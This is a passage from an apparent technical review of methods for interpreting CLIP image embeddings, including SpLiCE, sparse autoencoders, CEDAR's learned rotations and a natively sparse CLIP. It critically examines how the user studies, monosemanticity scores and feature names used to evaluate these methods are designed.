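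With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on a set of scenes, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. But the reconstructed embeddings were not very close to the originals, and their cosine similarity to them was often no higher than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the words capture the meaning of an image and miss only non-semantic noise. The accuracy figures can't establish this. *DEFTS* proved that zero-shot choices depend only on the part of the embedding in the span of the class names, and a sum of words could preserve most of that part while losing brushwork, layout or anything else that lacks a common name.

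The lists do allow some control. In celebrity portraits, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender, the only other property tested, fell only from 97% to 96%.

### Features learned from the embeddings

SpLiCE can only find what its vocabulary names. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with that of a method called DN-CBM, which learns its units. Sparse autoencoders are a common way to learn units from data. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained them on CLIP's image embeddings. A sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature activations a from an embedding v, then rebuilds the embedding from them:

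a = σ(E(v − b)), v̂ = Da + b

The function σ keeps only the largest activations, about 20 per image in most of the experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vector b to bring v̂ close to v. There can be as many features as embedding dimensions, or up to 64 times as many. In a variant called a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the features form nested groups, and each smaller group must roughly reconstruct v by itself.

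To measure whether a feature responds to one kind of thing, the group devised a monosemanticity score. Let aₙ be the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of images n and m according to a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. The score is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

Σₙ≠ₘ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σₙ≠ₘ aₙaₘ

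The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give any rarely active feature a score near zero, so the paper's high scores presumably come from the weighted average.

In CLIP's final embedding, the best original coordinate scored 0.01. The best feature of a Matryoshka autoencoder scored 0.82 with the same number of units and 1.00 with 64 times as many. The average score was 0.01 for the original coordinates and 0.16 for the autoencoder of the same width. It peaked at 0.23 with four times as many units and fell to 0.13 at the largest size. Very wide autoencoders thus contain more high-scoring features, but also many low-scoring ones.

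The score heavily penalizes ordinary coordinates because they are nonzero for every image. Suppose 1% of the images show parrots, which have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A unit with an activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else scores 0.9. If its activation for everything else is 0.5, it scores about 0.0004, though its top images are still all parrots. CLIP's original coordinates all scored almost exactly the same (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002), as they would if the score were just the average similarity of random images. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the features being inactive for most images, which the training enforces.

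Pach and colleagues also compared the score with people's judgements. For each of 1,000 pairs of units, participants saw the 16 images that activated each unit most and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The 71 participants gave three answers per pair. The majority agreed with the score in 56% of cases when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in about 93% or more when they differed by over 0.5. The score is therefore a good guide to whether a unit's top images look alike. Participants didn't have to name a unit or predict which new images would activate it.

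Changing a feature can also change what a model writes. The group inserted an autoencoder between LLaVA's CLIP image encoder and its language model. Raising a "pencil" feature turned a love poem into a poem about pencils, and lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA leave the knives out of a description that still mentioned the strawberries. In a larger test, the group showed LLaVA a blank image, raised each of 1,000 features in turn and asked for a one-word answer. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. This is good evidence that changing a feature controls the intended concept, but the similarity score doesn't measure unintended changes.

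### Rotating the space without enlarging it

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, doubt that readable units require a larger space. Their method, CEDAR, keeps CLIP's 768 dimensions and looks for better axes. It subtracts the mean embedding b and applies a rotation U. It then keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero, and rotates back:

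ẑ = Uᵀ Πₖ(U(z − b)) + b

Here Πₖ keeps k coordinates. Training chooses the U that minimises the sum of absolute differences between z and ẑ. The group writes U as the matrix exponential exp(A − Aᵀ), which preserves all lengths and angles, and trains A, which can be any square matrix. Training therefore can't reduce the error by stretching some directions and shrinking others. It begins with all coordinates and gradually reduces k to 10, after which k varies randomly between 1 and 19.

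Without Πₖ, every rotation would reconstruct the embedding perfectly. The choice of axes determines what Πₖ drops, so training favours axes on which each picture has a few large values and many small ones.

A two-dimensional example shows the steps. Take three embeddings, (4, 3), (−3, 4) and (3.4, 3.8), with the mean already subtracted. Keeping only the larger coordinate of the first would give (4, 0), a poor approximation. If the rows of U are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the rotated embeddings are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 1). Keeping only the larger coordinate of each (k = 1) leaves the first two unchanged. The third becomes (5, 0), which rotates back to (4, 3) and differs from the original by 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0.8 in the second.

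CEDAR names each axis after the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the axis's direction in the original space. The first axis points along (0.8, 0.6). If "dog" is at (0.6, 0.8), "wolf" at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1), their similarities to this axis are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, so it is named "dog". The second axis points along (−0.6, 0.8) and is named "grass", with a similarity of 0.8. The third picture has the coordinates dog 5 and grass 1, so with k = 1 its description is just "dog".

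### What people judged

Kubaty and colleagues ran three small user studies:

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 23 | For 8 images, compare two lists of five words | CEDAR and a Matryoshka autoencoder |
| Selection | 22 | For 8 images, pick every relevant word out of six | Three words from each of the same two methods |
| Captions | 21 | For 10 images, rate three descriptions from 1 to 3 | CEDAR, the full embedding, and sparsity without rotation |

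In the first study, participants more often preferred CEDAR's lists, whether slightly or strongly. In the second, they usually picked two or three of CEDAR's three words but at most one of the autoencoder's. In the third, captions generated from CEDAR's reduced embeddings got ratings close to those of captions generated from full embeddings. When the reduction kept the largest original coordinates instead of rotated ones, most captions got low ratings.

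None of these studies tested CLIP. The two studies of word lists used CoCa, a related model that also writes captions, and the caption study combined an image encoder called Swin with the language model GPT-2. The number of images was also small, so a few unusually good or bad lists could change the result. The caption study did not compare CEDAR with PCA, which would also concentrate variation in a few axes. It therefore shows that changing the axes helps a great deal, but not that CEDAR's training finds better axes than a standard method would.

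People in these studies judged whether the words suited the picture, but they couldn't see whether the words described the embedding. They would have given high ratings to excellent lists from a separate image-labelling program with no connection to CoCa. The user study of SpLiCE has the same problem. Participants rated the six most important concepts for each of 20 correctly classified ImageNet images, and found SpLiCE's concepts significantly more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two other methods. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant advantage in relevance to the model's prediction, which participants could only have guessed at.

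An older experiment required people to use a model's dimensions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave each participant a generated example, a target and one control per dimension. The participant adjusted the controls until the example was close enough to the target, and could always see the remaining distance. The software recorded every move, so the group could measure efficiency as well as success.

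This task can distinguish sets of axes that give the same projection. Suppose the target is 2 units larger than the example but equally bright. If the controls are size and brightness, moving the size control by 2 units is enough. If someone rotates the axes by 45 degrees, both controls have to move by 1.41 units, and moving either one alone also changes the brightness. The two-dimensional subspace is the same, but the size and brightness controls are much easier to understand.

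Ross and colleagues first used data with known factors: simple shapes, and curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. They compared models whose dimensions matched the true factors with autoencoders, whose dimensions usually mix them. Their task distinguished the two kinds of model much more reliably than asking people to guess the value of a single hidden dimension. On handwritten digits, where the true factors are unknown, training methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data also produced models that people understood better. Think-aloud interviews supported the quantitative results.

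This is better evidence that disentangled dimensions help people than any rating of word lists, but it comes from much smaller models; those for shapes and curves had five dimensions. A similar test of CLIP would need an image generator to display each change, and nobody could work with 768 controls at once. In a more realistic version, people could be given a handful of CEDAR's axes and asked to change one property of a picture, while a control group could use randomly rotated axes.

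### Whether the nearest word is the right name

Choosing the nearest word always produces a name, even when the best match is poor. If "dog" were missing from the vocabulary in the numerical example, the first axis would be called "wolf", with a similarity of 0.8. Gandelsman and colleagues suspected a similar gap in their pool of descriptions when they found no theme for many attention heads.

One of CEDAR's examples shows how a name can be too narrow. Kubaty and colleagues present an axis called "lure", but its top images show caught fish and people with fishing equipment, so "fishing" would fit better. Someone who trusted the label would expect pictures of bait and might be surprised to see people holding fish. The group cautions that such names are not causal explanations of what the model does.

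Negative values are another difficulty for CEDAR. Πₖ keeps coordinates with large absolute values, so a picture at (−4, −3) in the example would get the description "dog: −5", even though the word describes only the positive end of the axis. Bhalla and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of 71 pairs of opposites and found an average cosine of 0.14 after subtracting the mean, where exactly opposite directions would give −1. Adding "not" to a word left its embedding fairly close to the original, with a cosine of 0.61. The negative end of an axis therefore needs its own name. A second search, for words near the opposite direction, could find one.

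Names based on the strongest examples may also fail for weaker ones. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP embeddings and checked which ImageNet classes activated each feature. With 32 active features per image, on average only 22% of the images that activated a feature belonged to its most common class. With 128 active features, the figure was 10%. Giving more weight to strong activations raised these figures only to 29% and 17%. A low figure doesn't prove that a feature lacks a clear meaning, since a feature for stripes would respond to many classes. But naming such a feature after its most common class would give it the wrong name for most of the images that activate it.

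Accurate predictions from named features wouldn't show that the names fit the features, since Gare and colleagues got fairly high accuracy from similarities to random strings. A better test would be to give people only a feature's name and ask them to predict which new images activate it, including those that activate it weakly.

A feature's name may predict the right images without showing exactly what the feature responds to. A "dog" feature, for example, might respond to the whole animal or only to its fur. To study how much context a feature uses, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's patch tokens instead of its final embeddings. They cut two overlapping crops from an image, shifted by one patch. The shared patches contain identical pixels, so any change in where a feature is active must come from the patches' positions or their surroundings. They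 measured the average distance that activation would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, divided it by the diagonal of the shared area, and averaged the result over the five images that activate the feature most.

In CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, the shared area is 15 patches wide and 15 high, with a diagonal of 21.2. If a feature's activity moves 3 patches across and 4 down, the distance is 5 and the score is 5/21.2, or 0.24. The researchers set the boundary for this model at 0.20, which classed 27,887 features as stable, or "local", and 4,881 as unstable, or "global". Removing the stable features cut a segmentation score from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the unstable ones lowered it only to 26.4. Segmentation requires a label for each part of an image, so this result fits the idea that stable features carry local detail.

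The classification results were less consistent. Removing the stable features lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 78.3% in this model, but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% in a version that takes larger images. The score also can't distinguish a feature for the whole dog from a feature for fur, because both would move with the dog and count as local. Telling them apart would require other pictures, such as ones of a fur coat or a shaved dog.

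### What reconstruction error hides

Most of these methods learn by minimising reconstruction error, which researchers often report as the share of variance left unexplained. This share is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always guessing the mean. A low value shows that the features together approximate the embedding, but it is little evidence that the individual features make sense.

Two autoencoders can reconstruct embeddings equally well even though one has features that are easier to interpret. Jacquier and colleagues showed this by adding a training penalty on activations outside the largest k. With k = 64 on ImageNet, the explained variance stayed at 82.4%, but the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.464 to 0.505, and the share of images from a feature's most common class rose from 15% to 21%. Features can even become harder to interpret as reconstruction improves. When the group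 raised k from 32 to 128 without the penalty, the explained variance rose from 77.5% to 87.3%, but the monosemanticity score fell from 0.498 to 0.424.

The reconstruction error can also stay almost the same while the list of features changes. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP and then applied it to fine-tuned versions of CLIP. In one version, fine-tuned with a penalty that kept the new embeddings close to the old ones, the unexplained share of variance rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, but only 67% of the original features were preserved.

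Two feature directions with a cosine of 0.95 have a squared distance of only 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1. If "lawn" replaces "meadow" in a list, the reconstruction hardly changes, but a reader sees a different explanation. Morelli and colleagues interpret the change in their experiment as a real adaptation to the new task, which is plausible, but some of it could also come from swaps between near-equivalent features.

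Similar swaps could occur when the same autoencoder is trained twice from different random starting points. If "lawn" appeared in one run and "meadow" in the next, it would be unwise to treat either as a basic unit of what CLIP has learned. The evidence on this is indirect. Jacquier and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, but similar average scores don't imply that the same features returned. The label-free study of text-reading heads found almost the same ranking of heads after retraining, which is encouraging, but it didn't test individual features. A direct test would match each feature with its closest counterpart from another run, then check whether their directions, top images and names agree.

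CEDAR's axes may not be unique, which is the objection Kubaty and colleagues raise against enlarged representations. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs is harmless and leaves the error unchanged. But if the embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, every rotation would give the same average error, and the axes CEDAR returned would depend on where training started. The axes are well determined only to the extent that the data are sparse along some directions, and that needs checking in repeated runs.

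### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (*Sparse CLIP*, 2026) avoid reconstruction by training a new CLIP whose embeddings are sparse. They widen the embedding from 768 to 55,296 dimensions and replace every negative value with zero. After training with CLIP's usual matching loss, fewer than 1% of the coordinates are active for a typical input.

Forbidding negative values also rules out most rotations of the space. If two embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating them 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the model can't produce the second because it contains a negative value. Individual coordinates are therefore more likely to be meaningful than in ordinary CLIP.

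The model averaged 75.6% on six general classification sets, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It did slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the image that matches a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the model concentrates on an image's main subject, while captions often mention several. The wider output layer gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so the researchers can't tell whether sparsity itself helped.

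Most of the features respond to both images and text, so the words that activate a feature most can serve as its name. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier researchers found that most sparse features in ordinary CLIP respond only to images or only to text, which is another reason for caution about giving text names to CLIP's image features. Even in the new model, naming a feature takes some judgement. The top words for one feature are mainly British cities, while its top images show British money, buildings and food. Qin and colleagues call it "British", a sensible summary that they chose themselves.

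Features can change their meaning during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another went from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. These changes show that the name given to a feature can become wrong after more training. They all happened within a single training run, so they don't show what a second run would produce.

The lists are also longer than "sparse" suggests. A version with even fewer active features still uses an average of 344 for an ImageNet image. Bhalla and colleagues cite research that found people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. A reader would have to rely on the strongest few features and trust that the other 300 or so don't change the interpretation much. Because this is a new model, its features explain its own behaviour, not that of the CLIP models people already use.

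### A better rotation or more features

Kubaty and colleagues argue that much of CLIP's apparent entanglement comes from examining its embeddings along the wrong axes. Alternatively, CLIP may represent more features than it has dimensions. In that case, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

A plane with three features illustrates the second view. The features point in directions 120 degrees apart, and every picture contains exactly one of them. A dictionary with three units describes each picture with one number. With two perpendicular axes, at most one feature can lie along an axis, because no two features are perpendicular or opposite. The other two each need both coordinates. If the three features are equally common, the average description has at least 5/3 numbers instead of 1, however the axes are rotated.

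Kubaty and colleagues' own measurements on CLIP allow a comparison at equal reconstruction error:

| Method | Units available | Active at 25% unexplained | Active at 35% unexplained | Neighbour agreement at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.247 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6,144 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.296 |
| Top-k autoencoder | 6,144 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.352 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 6,144 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.323 |

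*Average number of active units per image, from Kubaty and colleagues. Neighbour agreement measures how well the reduced embeddings preserve which images are close together; higher is better.*

CEDAR is competitive when the description is very short and rough, but it needs almost three times as many active units as the best autoencoder for a more accurate description. Counting active units ignores dictionary size, although specifying 4 units out of 6,144 takes more information than specifying 4 out of 768. The paper includes a measure that accounts for this, and the BatchTopK autoencoder still does better at both levels of accuracy (32.9 against 57.4, and 13.3 against 16.3, where lower is better). The comparison may favour CEDAR, because it was trained with 1 to 19 active units, while the two Top-k autoencoders were trained with 32 or 64 and then tested with far fewer.

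The absolute counts are less reliable than the ranking. Jacquier and colleagues needed 32 active features to explain 77.5% of the variance in CLIP embeddings, while a similar autoencoder in the table explains 75% with 7.

Some evidence supports the case for new axes. In experiments by Pach and colleagues, a Matryoshka autoencoder with the same width as the original representation achieved about two thirds of the gain in average monosemanticity score that wider versions eventually reached. Readability therefore doesn't depend mainly on adding units. But this autoencoder isn't a rotation, because its feature directions don't have to be perpendicular. Saha and colleagues also found that general linear maps separated content from style better than rotations did, though not in CLIP.

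In small-scale tests by Qin and colleagues, forbidding negative values lowered accuracy at CLIP's normal width, and only widening the embedding made up for the loss. This suggests that a sparse, non-negative code needs more dimensions than a dense one, although the wider models also had more parameters.

A rotation seems good enough for roughly describing a picture in a few words, and it has the advantage that restoring the dropped coordinates recovers the exact embedding. It is less convincing as a full account of what CLIP represents, because CLIP can distinguish more than 768 kinds of object and the embedding space has only 768 perpendicular axes.

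### What a broad subspace can do that a list can't

Sparse methods work best for things that most pictures lack, such as printers and fishing rods. Every photograph has a brightness, a viewpoint and an arrangement of colours, so a sparse list has to use an entry for each such property in nearly every picture or leave it out. A subspace avoids this problem because it can record a continuous value for every image.

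Subspaces also preserve degrees of similarity. Suppose one painting activates a "watercolour" feature and another a "gouache" feature, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The paintings' lists of active features don't overlap, but within a style subspace that contains both directions, the paintings have a similarity of 0.9. The subspace is therefore more useful for finding pictures in a similar style, even if nobody can name its axes.

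Lists are also awkward for removing a broad property, because someone has to find every relevant entry. To make a bird classifier rely less on land backgrounds, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all phrases containing "forest" to zero. Accuracy for water birds on land rose from 48% to 60%. A background without an entry on that list, such as a farmyard, would be unaffected. A subspace computed from many backgrounds can cover ones that nobody listed, provided they vary along the same directions. But removing that subspace can also delete other information, and without readable axes, users may not notice.

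A researcher could combine the two approaches by first separating style from content and then applying CEDAR's rotation and sparsity step only within the style part. That would supply candidate axes for brushwork or palette without altering the split. The researcher would still need to test whether people can use an axis's name to predict new images, and whether moving along the axis changes only the property it names. Most current names lack these tests.
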